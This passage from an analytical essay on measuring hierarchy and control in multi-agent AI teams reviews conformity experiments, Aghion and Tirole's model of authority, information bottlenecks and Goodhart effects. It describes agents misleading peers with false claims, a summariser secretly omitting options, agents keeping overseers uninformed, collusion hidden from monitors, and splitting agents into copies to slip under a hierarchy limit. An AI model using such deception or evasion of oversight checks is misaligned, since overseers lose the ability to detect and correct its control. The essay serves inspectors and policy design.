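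The record of past meetings is good evidence that an agent can acquire influence without rank, but a model might also follow agent_57 to be on the winning side and not out of respect, because someone whose proposals have always won is a good guide to what the group will choose. The vote was also trivial. Most of the models ran at settings that produce nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 120 repeats of each prompt provide much less evidence than 120 different decisions would.

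The motive may not matter much to an inspector, though, because the record let agent_57 get votes in a way that a list of command links wouldn't show. A designer could weaken this influence by hiding the names of earlier speakers, but the agents then couldn't learn who usually gives good advice.

### One agent against the group

Agents can also lead without authority by persuading others, but experiments so far have tested persuasion less directly than deference. In YS's study, the researcher interrupted each discussion with a message from an agent who admitted to serious concerns about the rule and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. Since 16 of the 20 agents privately shared these concerns, the group should have been easy to lead.

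Most scenarios did not meet YS's criterion for success, which was a rise in public opposition of more than 30 percentage points. For seven of the eight models, at most 26 per cent of scenarios met it, and for one of these, Kimi-K2.7, none did. For GPT-4o, 48 per cent did.

The dissenter did better with some models when it falsely claimed that several people had privately agreed with it. Its success rate rose from 48 to 64 per cent with GPT-4o and from 9 to 47 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B. When it instead announced, accurately, that 80 per cent of the group had opposed the rule in an anonymous poll, the rates were only 25 and 36 per cent respectively. At least with these two models, an agent that wants to lead others may therefore have more success with a vague false claim than with an accurate figure.

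A fixed message is a weak test of persuasion, because the dissenter couldn't answer objections or adapt its case to its audience. Qu's invented peers gave no reasons, which Qu and colleagues suggest may be why unanimous correct peers helped comparatively little. Bito and colleagues cite simulated debates by Min Choi and others (2025), in which agents thought to be more capable substantially influenced the rest. But these debates also mix the effects of reputation and argument. To isolate persuasion, an experimenter would have to keep the speaker's name and standing the same and vary only the quality of its reasons.

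### When nobody is speaking

Most of these experiments show a model an opinion and describe the result as conformity to whoever held it, but the model might be responding to the text. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the speaker. They asked six open models the 2,500 questions that Qu and colleagues had used. They then inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, usually the alternative the model had considered most likely, and asked again.

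| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six lines from named peers in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| Six lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

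Unattributed lines such as "The answer is B" made the models abandon two-thirds of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to an expert panel raised that share by 12.9 points. Attributing them to numbered people made the models slightly less likely to change their answers, and attributing them to a document was as persuasive as attributing them to professors. When the researchers hid the answer options, the expert panel added only 2.1 points over the unattributed lines.

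Repetition could also sway the models as a majority would. In a smaller test on two of the models, a single line with no speaker misled them 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for a single line from a named speaker. Six identical lines misled them 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for six different speakers.

This casts the most doubt on the main result of Qu and colleagues, an earlier paper that shares two authors and a set of questions with Hu and Qu. In the earlier experiment, unanimous wrong peers misled models in 62.9 per cent of cases. In the later one, a similar set of models gave up 66.5 per cent of their correct answers with no peers at all, so the earlier figure is poor evidence that the models were yielding to a group. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the two experiments used different prompts and different methods of choosing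 the wrong answers.

Comparisons that keep the opinion fixed and change only its source are safer. The few points that Qu and colleagues attribute to a title come from such a comparison, as does the earlier finding that models conform more to peers labelled as their own kind. The second experiment by Choi and colleagues also qualifies, because it changed a name and kept the conversation the same. Bito's models read the same opinions before the secret and public ballots, and the prompts differed by one sentence, so repeated text can't easily explain why the models voted differently. The result for agent_57 also holds, since each speaker expressed the same preference once.

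YS's overall conformity rates are more open to doubt, because the study never showed agents the rule without some sign of support for it. But the 66.5 per cent can't simply be subtracted from those rates, because deciding what to say about a policy is a different task from choosing between answers.

A message with no speaker may be the wrong baseline for a team. Messages between agents normally have a sender, so it is often more relevant to compare an expert with an ordinary colleague. The expert panel misled the models 22 points more often than the numbered people did. Some of this difference came from the introduction describing the panel rather than from the word "expert", but a real team could contain such introductions too.

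Hu and Qu tested small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the one family where they could compare three sizes, the larger models were more easily swayed. Models above 9 billion parameters might still keep their correct answers more often.

Taken at face value, the results mean that less of the influence among agents counts as deference, though the total influence is the same. An agent may influence another by placing a sentence in its context, even without a title, a reputation or a name, and a cap on command links doesn't prevent this.

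### Rank in groups that organise themselves

A leader who emerges in one vote may be gone by the next, so some researchers have run groups for longer to look for lasting differences in rank. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. In each round the agents formed communities, discussed what to produce, and could propose how other agents should divide their labour between three goods. Each agent then decided for itself and did not have to accept any proposal.

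The researchers gave each agent a *decision authority* score based on how closely others' choices matched its proposals. If the k-th proposal was pₖ and the agent who received it chose aₖ, the score depends on

w Σₖ ‖pₖ − aₖ‖²

where w = 1 + 1/K and K is the number of proposals the agent made to others. The score approaches 1 as this total shrinks and 0 as it grows. An agent that makes no proposals to others scores 0.

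Differences in the score persisted. The agents that made the most proposals had the highest authority, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.8 whether the families had the same skills or different ones. How elaborately an agent spoke, how well off it was and how closely it identified with others had no reliable independent effect. Ji and colleagues conclude that authority came from controlling the agenda.

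The score doesn't show that the proposals caused the choices, so a chameleon of the kind Dahl described would score well. Because an agent that proposes nothing automatically scores 0, part of the link between proposals and authority is built into the measure.

The researchers also built in some of the conditions for rank by creating the families and giving each agent extra modules for judging others' conduct and updating its loyalties. When they removed those modules, average authority fell by 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and by 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Several of the figures for the first two models are identical, which may be a mistake. Even so, the fall suggests that the lasting ranks depended a good deal on modules that most working agents don't have.

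Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, studied groups closer to those that companies use. She ran about 25,000 tasks, such as reviewing a program's security or planning a migration, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned a role to every other agent. In another, agents acted in a fixed order, read the finished work of those before them, and either chose their own roles or opted out of the task. In a third, all the agents chose simultaneously, knowing only the others' past roles.

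On complex tasks with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 for quality, 14 per cent higher than the coordinator's 0.767. With two other models, the gain was about 12 per cent. In a smaller trial, complete freedom did worst, scoring 0.503 against 0.724 for the fixed order, because agents couldn't see one another's current work and duplicated it. A language model graded all the results.

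This is encouraging for a hierarchy limit, because the most successful arrangement had no command links between agents. It agrees with the Leiden experiment, in which removing a manager's right to reject work did no measurable harm. But agents can have unequal influence even when none of them commands the others. The designer fixed the order of the 16 agents, so the other 15 all read the first agent's work and none of them read the last agent's. A graph with an arrow from each agent to everyone who reads its work has a global reaching centrality of 8/15, or 0.53, whereas the group's command graph scores 0.

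Dochkina also reports that the depth of hierarchy in her groups rose from 1 to 2 as they grew, though no one imposed it. Two levels is still shallow, and depth doesn't measure whether the agents at the top could steer the others towards their own ends. Some of the specialisation consisted of agents not taking part, as was the case for about 45 per cent of them in groups of 256.

The teams that agents formed in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face aren't proof of leadership either, since a division of labour can develop without a leader.

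Both studies suggest that agents can organise themselves without formal authority, but neither measures what any single agent could make the others do. The evidence that agents follow unappointed leaders is therefore strongest in short experiments, where a reputation or title changes some models' choices, and weakest for lasting control. It shows that agents can still influence each other when nobody commands them, but it isn't enough to estimate how much influence a commander would keep after losing the right to command.

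### Removing only the command link

An experiment could directly measure whether agents follow leaders who have no right to command. The Leiden study nearly did this, but its two teams differed in more than the Manager's authority. A better test would keep the leader's title, information and messages the same in both teams and give every worker the same chance to revise. In the first team, the rules would make the leader's instructions binding, and the software would reject work that departed from them. In the second, the rules would describe the same messages as advice, and the software would accept whatever the workers chose.

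The experimenter would toss a coin to decide which of two plans the leader named, without telling the workers. As in the causal view, the leader's effect is the resulting change in the probability that a worker chooses plan X. If this effect is E₁ with the command link and E₀ without it, the share of influence that remains is

r = E₀ / E₁

If the summariser S had a right to command each worker and the software enforced it perfectly, its effect on a worker would be 1. Without that right, its effect is 0.7, so r is 0.7 and deleting the command link removes only 30 per cent of S's influence over each worker.

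Testing more teams could explain the remainder. One team would have binding rules but no software to enforce them, to test whether workers respect the right to command for its own sake. Another would have a leader with no title, and a third would show workers the same sentence with no sender. If the sentence alone shifted each worker's choice by 0.5, only 0.2 of S's effect would depend on having a sender, and even less might depend on the sender's title.

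An experimenter would need at most about 1,500 independent runs for each recommendation in each team to estimate the difference between E₁ and E₀ to within 0.05. That is feasible for software, though expensive if every run is a long task. The experimenter would have to repeat the test for each model, because the same wrong peers misled one model almost every time and another less than a fifth of the time.

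A cap on command links would be nearly enough to limit hierarchy if r were close to 0, but it would change little beyond the settings if r were close to 1. In some runs, the leader should recommend a plan that the workers have the evidence to recognize as plainly worse, because a limit on hierarchy matters most when followers have a good reason to refuse.

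## Whether control over information amounts to authority

In that test, the leader would have the same information with and without the right to command, so the test couldn't show how much of the influence that remained without that right came from the information. Nearly all of the summariser S's influence might come from information, since the workers haven't read the reports. Whether a measure of hierarchy should place S above the workers depends on whether supplying information can amount to authority.

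### A principal who can't look into everything

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who has the right to decide and an agent who may know more. The principal can choose one of several projects or none. The agent investigates them and recommends one, but the principal can also investigate and overrule the recommendation. At first the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one without knowing more about it.

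The principal works to learn what every project is worth, and she succeeds with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth b to him. α is how closely their interests agree. In the simplest version, it is the probability that they have the same favourite, and if they don't, each party's favourite is worth nothing to the other.

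There are three possibilities:

- The principal learns the facts, with probability E. She picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends.
- Only the agent learns them, with probability (1 − E)e. He recommends his favourite, and she approves it because it is worth αB to her on average, which is better than nothing.
- Neither learns them, and no project goes ahead.

In the second case, the principal still has formal authority, but the agent has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Each party works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gained:

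- Principal: (1 − αe)B = marginal cost of raising E
- Agent: (1 − E)b = marginal cost of raising e

The principal has less reason to investigate if the agent is well informed and shares her interests, and the agent has less reason to investigate if she is likely to overrule him.

Suppose B = b = 1 and α = 0.5, and that effort costs the principal 0.75E² and the agent 0.5e². The conditions become 1 − 0.5e = 1.5E and 1 − E = e, which give E = e = 0.5. The principal makes her own choice half the time, approves the agent's choice a quarter of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining quarter.

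If the principal has three such agents with separate tasks, she divides her attention equally among them. The cost of her attention depends on the total, so it is 0.75(3E)². Her condition becomes 1 − 0.5e = 4.5E, which gives E = 0.125 and e = 0.875. Each agent's proposal now goes through 77 per cent of the time, although the principal has kept all her rights.

| Situation | Principal learns, E | Agent learns, e | Agent's proposal goes through, (1 − E)e |
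|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, α = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| One agent, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One agent, α = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three agents, α = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.77 |

Part of the shift occurs because the agents work harder when they expect fewer interruptions. An AI sub-agent might work equally hard either way, but overload would still increase its real authority. If e stayed at 0.5, each proposal would go through 42 per cent of the time with three agents and 25 per cent with one.

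The principal may be happy with this. Her average gain per task, before the cost of her effort, falls from 0.625 to 0.508, but after that cost she earns 1.42 from three tasks, compared with 0.44 from one. Aghion and Tirole find that the best size for a firm always leaves the superior overloaded, because being too busy to interfere is a credible way to reward initiative. An operator who adds sub-agents until nobody can check their work may therefore be acting sensibly, even though doing so gives away most of the control recorded in the settings.

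Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose the principal can start checking only after she receives a proposal, a project earns money until it becomes obsolete, and she has a steady chance of about 10 per cent an hour of finding her own favourite. With α = 0.5, checking is worthwhile only while the project has more than ten hours of useful life left. She would spend up to 14 hours checking a 24-hour project but would approve an eight-hour project at once. A human principal overseeing agents that make decisions within minutes is in the same position as with the eight-hour project, because she has too little time for checking to be worthwhile.

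If a project that suited only the agent gave her a payoff of −2 instead of 0, her expected payoff from approving blindly would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and she should refuse. Her right to refuse then matters again if the agent's information is *hard*, meaning that she can verify it once he shows it to her, because she can withhold approval until he proves that the project isn't one of the harmful ones. If it is *soft*, meaning a bare suggestion, she can only trust him or turn him down.

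The agent may also prefer to keep the principal uninformed. If she learns the facts, he gets his favourite option only when it is also hers, which happens half the time in the example. If she doesn't, he gets it whenever he has learned the facts himself, which with three agents is 87.5 per cent of the time. An agent with the right to decide doesn't have this motive, because a better-informed principal can only offer him ideas. Aghion and Tirole conclude that when interests conflict enough, agents share more information if nobody can overrule them. A command link can therefore help create an information bottleneck, and a hierarchy limit that removes the link might also loosen the bottleneck.

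### Options that never come to a vote

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent's proposal reaches the principal, but power can also keep an issue from being raised. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that political scientists who studied only decisions were missing a large part of power. They used the term nondecision-making for the use of a community's values and procedures to confine decisions to "safe" issues. In a study they cited, school administrators in a small American town had serious grievances, but they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote. They kept quiet, so a researcher who counted votes on school policy would have found no conflict.

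Suppose the reports that the summariser S reads also describe a plan Z, which is better than both X and Y, and S never mentions it. S might describe X and Y so neutrally that it has no effect on the choice between them. The earlier calculations of its influence would then give 0, even though S alone had ruled out the best plan. An inspector measuring control over the agenda therefore has to start from the options in the source reports, not the ones S presents.

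One objection to the idea of nondecisions is that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can observe the suppressed grievance and the practices that suppress it. Suppression is easier to observe with AI agents, because an operator who keeps the logs can compare what S read with what it passed on.

Agents that handle information for others differ in what they can hide. A summariser can leave out both options and evidence. If it quotes passages and cites their sources, the receiver can verify what the summary includes, but must go back to the original reports to find out what it omits. A retrieval agent searches for documents and returns whole ones, so the receiver can verify what they say. It can still hide a document by not returning it, since the receiver is unlikely to ask for one it has never heard of.

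A router decides which agent gets each message or task, so it can keep an objection from the one agent entitled to act on it without changing the message. A ranker orders results without removing any, so its influence depends on how far down the list the receiver reads. If the receiver has time to read only the first five of 200 results, the ranker has in practice removed the other 195.

### Hierarchy as the direction of information flow

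If supplying information gives an agent power, one could define hierarchy by who listens to whom. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) takes this approach, treating a system as more hierarchical the more consistently information and influence flow from higher levels to lower ones, and less hierarchical if agents mostly listen to each other.

Their measure, *trophic incoherence*, comes from research on food webs. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times agent i has listened to agent j. The method gives each agent i a level hᵢ, chosen so that speakers are as close as possible to one level above their listeners. The score is the average squared error:

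F = Σ wᵢⱼ (hⱼ − hᵢ − 1)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

An F of 0 means that every speaker is exactly one level above its listeners. If all the agents listen to one another equally, they are all on the same level and F is 1.

The summariser's team scores 0, meaning it is perfectly hierarchical. If S listened to each worker as often as the worker listened to S, the score would be 1. If each worker listened to S three times for every time S listened back, it would be 0.75. This score improves on global reaching centrality, which falls to 0 once every worker can reply, even if they rarely do.

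But F measures only how consistent the direction is. It is 0 for a pair of agents in which one listens to the other, and also 0 for a group of 10,000 agents that all listen to one speaker, so a cap based on F would treat the two groups the same way.

Mao and Tino used the measure to study how hierarchy might arise among equals. Their simulated agents, which are much simpler than language models, move around a landscape looking for food. They forage in groups of three, and one member of each group becomes the speaker. Agents with higher ability are more likely to speak, receive more of the food and have more offspring. Each child inherits an ability close to that of its more able parent, sometimes with a random mutation. The researchers varied how much the first generation differed in ability and how large the mutations were, and ran each combination 20 times for 30,000 steps.

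The size of the mutations mattered most. Average starting ability was 100, and when the mutations had a standard deviation of 0.1 or less, F stayed above 0.9 and no lasting hierarchy formed. At about 0.5, only some runs became hierarchical. At 1 or 2, a stable hierarchy formed consistently. The initial differences in ability mainly affected the early stages. Mao and Tino conclude that a group can develop lasting ranks from simple local interactions, without anyone appointing a leader.

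The rule for choosing speakers probably explains much of this. An agent's chance of speaking is proportional to the exponential of its ability, so an agent with an ability of 101 is 2.7 times as likely to speak as one with 100, and an agent with 105 is 148 times as likely. Once mutations create gaps of a few points, the same agents will do nearly all the talking. The links also record only who spoke, not whether a message changed what a listener did. The simulations are therefore good evidence that small differences can grow into a consistent pattern of listening, but they provide little evidence that this pattern gives any agent control.

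### A wiki with no gatekeeper

A group can also share information through a medium that no member controls. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made more than 13,000 edits to a few small German wikis, where they left questions and answers for other agents taking the same tests. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the public record of these edits to study how the agents influenced one another. It focuses on 1,201 usernames that had written on at least one page about a test. Half of those with more than one edit were active for about two hours or less, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards.

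No agent summarised the wiki for the others or decided what they could see. Anyone could create a page or add to one, and the only general index was a list of recent edits. A human moderator eventually deleted almost everything, but most pages survived for days, so they outlasted the agents that wrote them.

De Marzo and colleagues found that when agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their messages, they picked each option with a probability close to its share of what they could see. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, about a fifth of the agents joining an existing page chose it. Current visibility mattered more than past success. Among pages with similar numbers of previous writers, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a new writer as one with a single edit. When the number of recent edits was similar, having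 a few previous writers roughly doubled a page's chance, but having more, up to 50, did not increase it further.

Usernames followed the same pattern. Agents assembled them from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout", and the 1,201 names contained only 256 different pieces. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers who copied each piece from one of the last 30 names 93 per cent of the time and otherwise invented one. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, and its most popular piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 for the most popular piece in the real data. No name in the simulation was better or more prestigious than another.

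For wording, the researchers compared 17 pairs of rival forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question of a test. They modelled the probability that an agent used form A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities of using each form when only the other is in view. These two floors represent the agents' own habits. They added up to 0.09 on average for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation. Changing a page from all "#4" to all "R4" would therefore raise an agent's probability of writing "R4" by about 0.91, if the relationship is causal.

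That is a larger shift than the 0.7 that S produces in each worker, yet no agent held S's position. Everyone who had written on the page shared the influence, and the earliest writers had the most. Suppose the first agent uses form A, the two floors are equal, and later agents follow the formula. After 100 uses, A's expected share would still be 84 per cent for a typical coined term, compared with 65 per cent for a typical habit. New terms are easier to establish because agents have no existing habit to return to.

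De Marzo and colleagues regard this as a safety problem because anyone who wrote early, or while the others were quiet, could steer later agents without access to their models or prompts. But the first writer of "R4" didn't have the kind of control that matters for a hierarchy limit, because it soon left and couldn't adjust its message to how others responded. Someone who kept returning to the page could make those adjustments, and would have control even with no more right to edit than anyone else.

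This conclusion is limited because the researchers had no record of what the agents read and had to infer it from the page and its list of edits. Agents on the same page were often taking the same test and may have relied on the same model, so they could have written alike without copying, though this is less likely to explain newly coined terms. The study measured attention, names and wording, but didn't test whether agents would accept a false answer as readily as a new abbreviation.

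Defining hierarchy by the direction of information also creates a problem on the wiki, because later writers can read earlier ones but not the reverse. If ten agents write on a page in turn and each reads all its predecessors once, F is 0.27. Mao and Tino count a hierarchy as stable if the median score across runs is below 0.45 and the runs agree closely. The page would meet both conditions, since its score would be the same in every run. It would therefore look strongly hierarchical only because of the order in which the agents wrote.

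### Does it matter who holds the bottleneck?

People disagree in these cases about whether every information bottleneck is a position of power or only some are. On the broad view, even an honest summariser holds such a position, because somebody could change its instructions. An inspector can also find a bottleneck before it does any harm, by listing who can read what. Aghion and Tirole's definition supports this view, because under it an agent has real authority whenever an uninformed principal approves its proposal, even if the two agree completely.

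On the narrow view, information gives its holder authority only if the holder can choose what to pass on for its own ends and the receiver can't check it. Otherwise, clocks and thermometers would have authority over the people who consult them. If the agent's and principal's interests fully coincide (α = 1 in Aghion and Tirole's model), the agent makes every decision, but each is the one the principal would have made, so it seems odd to say that the principal has lost control.

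Bachrach and Baratz give this side another argument, because they hold that power requires a conflict of values and a threatened sanction. A soldier who stops at a sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries isn't subject to the sentry's power, even though the sentry is armed. They would say he accepts the sentry's *authority*, meaning that he finds the order reasonable by his own standards, not that the sentry has a formal right to give it. By this test, S has no power over the workers in any case, since it can't punish them. If S secretly left out plan Z to get its way, they would call this manipulation, in which the target doesn't realise that anyone is demanding anything.

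When the supplier is a language model, the two views are closer than they appear. A summariser, unlike a thermometer, can nearly always choose what to report, so the first condition of the narrow view usually holds, at least as a capacity. The remaining disagreement is mostly about checking, and an experimenter could test it on a team like the summariser's.

| Change to the team | Result that favours the broad view | Result that favours the narrow view |
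|---|---|---|
| Replace S with an agent that has different instructions and no record | The workers follow it just as readily | They follow it only after it has proved reliable |
| Let the workers open the reports, and plant serious omissions in S's summaries | They rarely look, and the omissions still decide the vote | They catch most of the omissions and outvote S |
| Give the workers many more decisions to make | They stop checking | They keep checking the decisions that matter |
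| Compare an S that wants plan X with one that has no aim but habitually leaves out costs | Both lead the team to equally bad decisions | Only the S with an aim of its own does serious harm |

In the first test, the experimenter should tell the workers about the replacement, or they would have no reason to change their behaviour. In the other tests, counting how often the workers reject S's advice wouldn't be enough because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, a subordinate may propose only what the superior will accept.

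No experiment described so far has run these tests, but two come close to the second and third, and both favour the broad view. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could have read, and they did so more often after many earlier requests. Hu and Qu's models often gave up correct answers in response to unsupported assertions. In both cases, the receivers had the means to resist bad information but often didn't use them.

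The narrow view is right that controlling a bottleneck isn't authority if its users reliably check what comes through it. A definition should therefore be based on how often receivers catch planted errors and omissions, rather than on whether they are able to check. Whether the agent controlling the bottleneck has its own goals matters for assigning blame, but a limit on such control need not depend on it, because workers who can't detect a biased summariser's distortions can't detect a careless one's mistakes either.

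## Which definition holds when agents adapt to it

An inspector could learn a good deal by planting errors in the summaries of a team whose designers had never heard of the test. Once a rule depends on the result, designers have a reason to change whatever the test measures, and so do agents that can reach their goals more easily if the team passes. An accurate definition of hierarchy could therefore become useless within a year.

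This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose that in most existing teams with many levels of command, one agent controls the rest. If a regulator caps the number of levels, designers may build flat teams in which one agent still controls the rest, and the number of levels will no longer predict control.

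This can happen without anyone cheating. If a developer tries fifty designs and keeps only those that pass, some will have passed because the rule measures the wrong thing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a similar warning about collusion. Monitoring messages is a good way to detect agents that openly agree to collude, but optimising agents against that signal will encourage less visible kinds of collusion.

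### Rules as a game

*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for judging people by their features, and Contestant then changes those features, at a cost, to get a better verdict. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, write this as choosing the action a that maximises

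f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where x stands for the original features, f for the value of the verdict and c for the cost of the change. Jury's best rule is the one that classifies most accurately after everyone has adapted.

Suppose an inspector wants to fail every agent that can shift a team's decision by 0.5 or more. Passing is worth 2 units to an operator, who can lower the measured shift without changing the real one, at a cost of 1 unit per 0.1. If the inspector sets the limit at 0.5, an agent with a real shift of 0.65 will pass, because disguising it costs only slightly more than 1.5 units. If the inspector lowers the limit to 0.3, disguising a shift of 0.5 or more costs more than passing is worth, but an operator whose agent has a harmless shift of 0.4 must then pay to pass. *Strategic Classification* shows that, for a natural class of cost functions, the inspector (which it calls Jury) can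 get arbitrarily close to the best achievable result, even with incomplete information.

Miller and colleagues distinguish *gaming*, in which people change the rule's verdict without changing the quality it is meant to assess, from *improvement*, in which they change both. Their example is a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more will improve. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise an applicant's score but not their skill.

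A hierarchy limit is meant to assess control. An operator who replaces the summariser S with several copies that give the same advice games the rule, while one who lets the workers read the reports reduces S's control. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause the quality being assessed. They also show that a rule based on a symptom can encourage improvement if changing the cause along with the symptom takes less effort than changing the symptom alone.

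This supports the causal view. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that rules based on causes can still classify well after people adapt to them. However, the paper considers only one round of adaptation, and agents could adapt many times.

### French firms with 49 employees

Under French labour law, a firm with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. Twelve per cent of firms stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52. The paper estimated that the requirements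 cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

A firm can also avoid the threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries, much as an operator might split an agent. Garicano and colleagues found the same drop at 50 among firms that belonged to no group, so splitting can't explain all of it. The drop was less pronounced when they added subsidiaries together, which may mean some groups had split to avoid the rules. Splitting a company is expensive because each subsidiary needs its own accounts and must show that it operates autonomously, whereas an operator can copy an agent in seconds.

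It is less clear that many firms actually stayed small. The tax records give the number of employees each firm declared. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) calculated the number from social security records instead, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Near the threshold, the share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two. Some firms seem to have declared 49 when they had more than 70.

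Garicano and colleagues argued that inspections and penalties made widespread lying unlikely. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the tax authorities generally don't check the reported number of workers, because it doesn't usually affect a firm's taxes, and that firms face no real penalty for getting it wrong. The pattern of understatements is hard to explain as random error, so much of the peak probably came from misreporting. Garicano and colleagues did find that investment per worker rose near the threshold, which suggests some real adjustment, but understating the number of workers could raise that figure too.

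Misreporting also helped firms avoid the law's requirements. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared number of employees reached 50, but it didn't jump when the number calculated from social security records reached 50. The works council requirement legally depends on full-time equivalents, not the declared number.

A hierarchy limit that relied on how operators describe their agents' roles could fail in the same way. An inspector would do better to check what the software allows each agent to do.

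### What a lasting definition would need

The following list of requirements is this reference's own, not an established standard:

- The verdict should stay the same if a designer renames roles, relays messages through another agent or splits one agent into several, unless the change also alters who controls whom.
- The definition should register control that an agent holds but hasn't used.
- An inspector should be able to apply it at a bearable cost.
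- It should spare ordinary expertise, so that a team doesn't have to ignore a reliable adviser in order to comply.

None of the five views meets every requirement.

| View | Renaming | Relaying | Splitting | Unused control | Cost | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Passes | Fails for advice | Fails | Registers formal rights only | Low | Spares it |
| Power over outcomes | Passes | Can fail | Can fail | Registers it | Moderate to high | Spares it |
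| Causal control | Passes | Passes | Passes if the inspector tests groups | Registers it if the inspector tries the unused action | High | Penalises it if only the size of the effect counts |
| Separate actors | Passes | Doesn't apply | Passes for copies | Doesn't apply | Moderate | Doesn't apply |
| Case by case | Passes | Passes | Passes | Registers it | High and slow | Spares it, but unpredictably |

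All five views can pass the renaming test if the inspector ignores labels and looks at what agents can do. If giving an agent a new title makes the workers obey it more, the causal verdict should change, because the agent has gained influence.

The main weakness of the command view is that an agent can split itself into copies. If a rule allows at most five direct subordinates, a manager with fifteen can comply by becoming three copies with five each. The chain of command still shows orders passed through a deputy, but it doesn't show advice passed through another agent, because neither the adviser nor the agent relaying the advice has a command link to anyone.

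Relaying requests through a second agent can make power over outcomes look more widely shared than it is. If an agent that could make a payment alone must now send its request through another agent that could refuse but never does, the smallest coalition that can make the payment grows from one agent to two. Splitting a password between two copies of an agent has the same effect. Wu and colleagues' stricter test, which discounts a reviewer that the first agent can always satisfy, would correct some of these errors.

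The causal view works well with relays. If another agent faithfully repeats S's recommendation to the workers, S still shifts each of them by 0.7, but the global reaching centrality of the communication graph falls from 1 to 0.81 because the relay can now reach the workers too. Trophic incoherence, the measure based on who listens to whom, stays at 0 when an operator adds a relay or splits S, but only because it doesn't depend on how many agents are listening.

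Counting separate actors can reverse the effect of splitting, but it doesn't rank them, so most of the other requirements don't apply. An investigator who judges each case can in principle meet every requirement except the one about cost. Success depends on the investigator's skill, time and access to evidence, and two investigators may disagree about the same team.

### Three summarisers instead of one

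Suppose the operator of the summariser's team replaces S with three identical copies. Each copy reads all the reports and advises one worker, and the workers respond as before. Since the copies have the same instructions and read the same reports, they always make the same recommendation.

The communication graph now has six agents and three arrows. Each copy can reach one of the five other agents, so its reach is 1/5 = 0.2, while each worker's reach is 0. The global reaching centrality is therefore (3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.12, down from 1.

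An inspector who tests the copies one at a time will also find less influence. A worker's vote changes the majority only if the other two workers disagree. If their summarisers both recommend Y, each chooses X with probability 0.2, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Changing the remaining copy's recommendation from Y to X raises the probability of a majority for X by 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224.

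| Recommendations | Probability that the team chooses X | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Y, Y, Y | 0.104 | |
| X, Y, Y | 0.328 | 0.224 |
| X, X, Y | 0.846 | 0.518 |
| X, X, X | 0.972 | 0.126 |

The three increases add up to 0.868, exactly the effect S had alone. So the split changed the inspector's measurements but not the effect of the advice.

Testing one copy during a normal run could be even more misleading. If all three recommend X and the inspector changes one recommendation to Y, the probability of choosing X falls by only 0.126. Each copy's effect would fall below the illustrative limit of 0.2, which an operator could use to rebut a presumption of control. The presumptions wouldn't apply either, since no copy is the only reader of the reports, and the presumption about shared models covers only the agents that vote. An investigator with discretion could still find control, and the rule's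 author could extend the presumption about shared models to agents that advise the voters.

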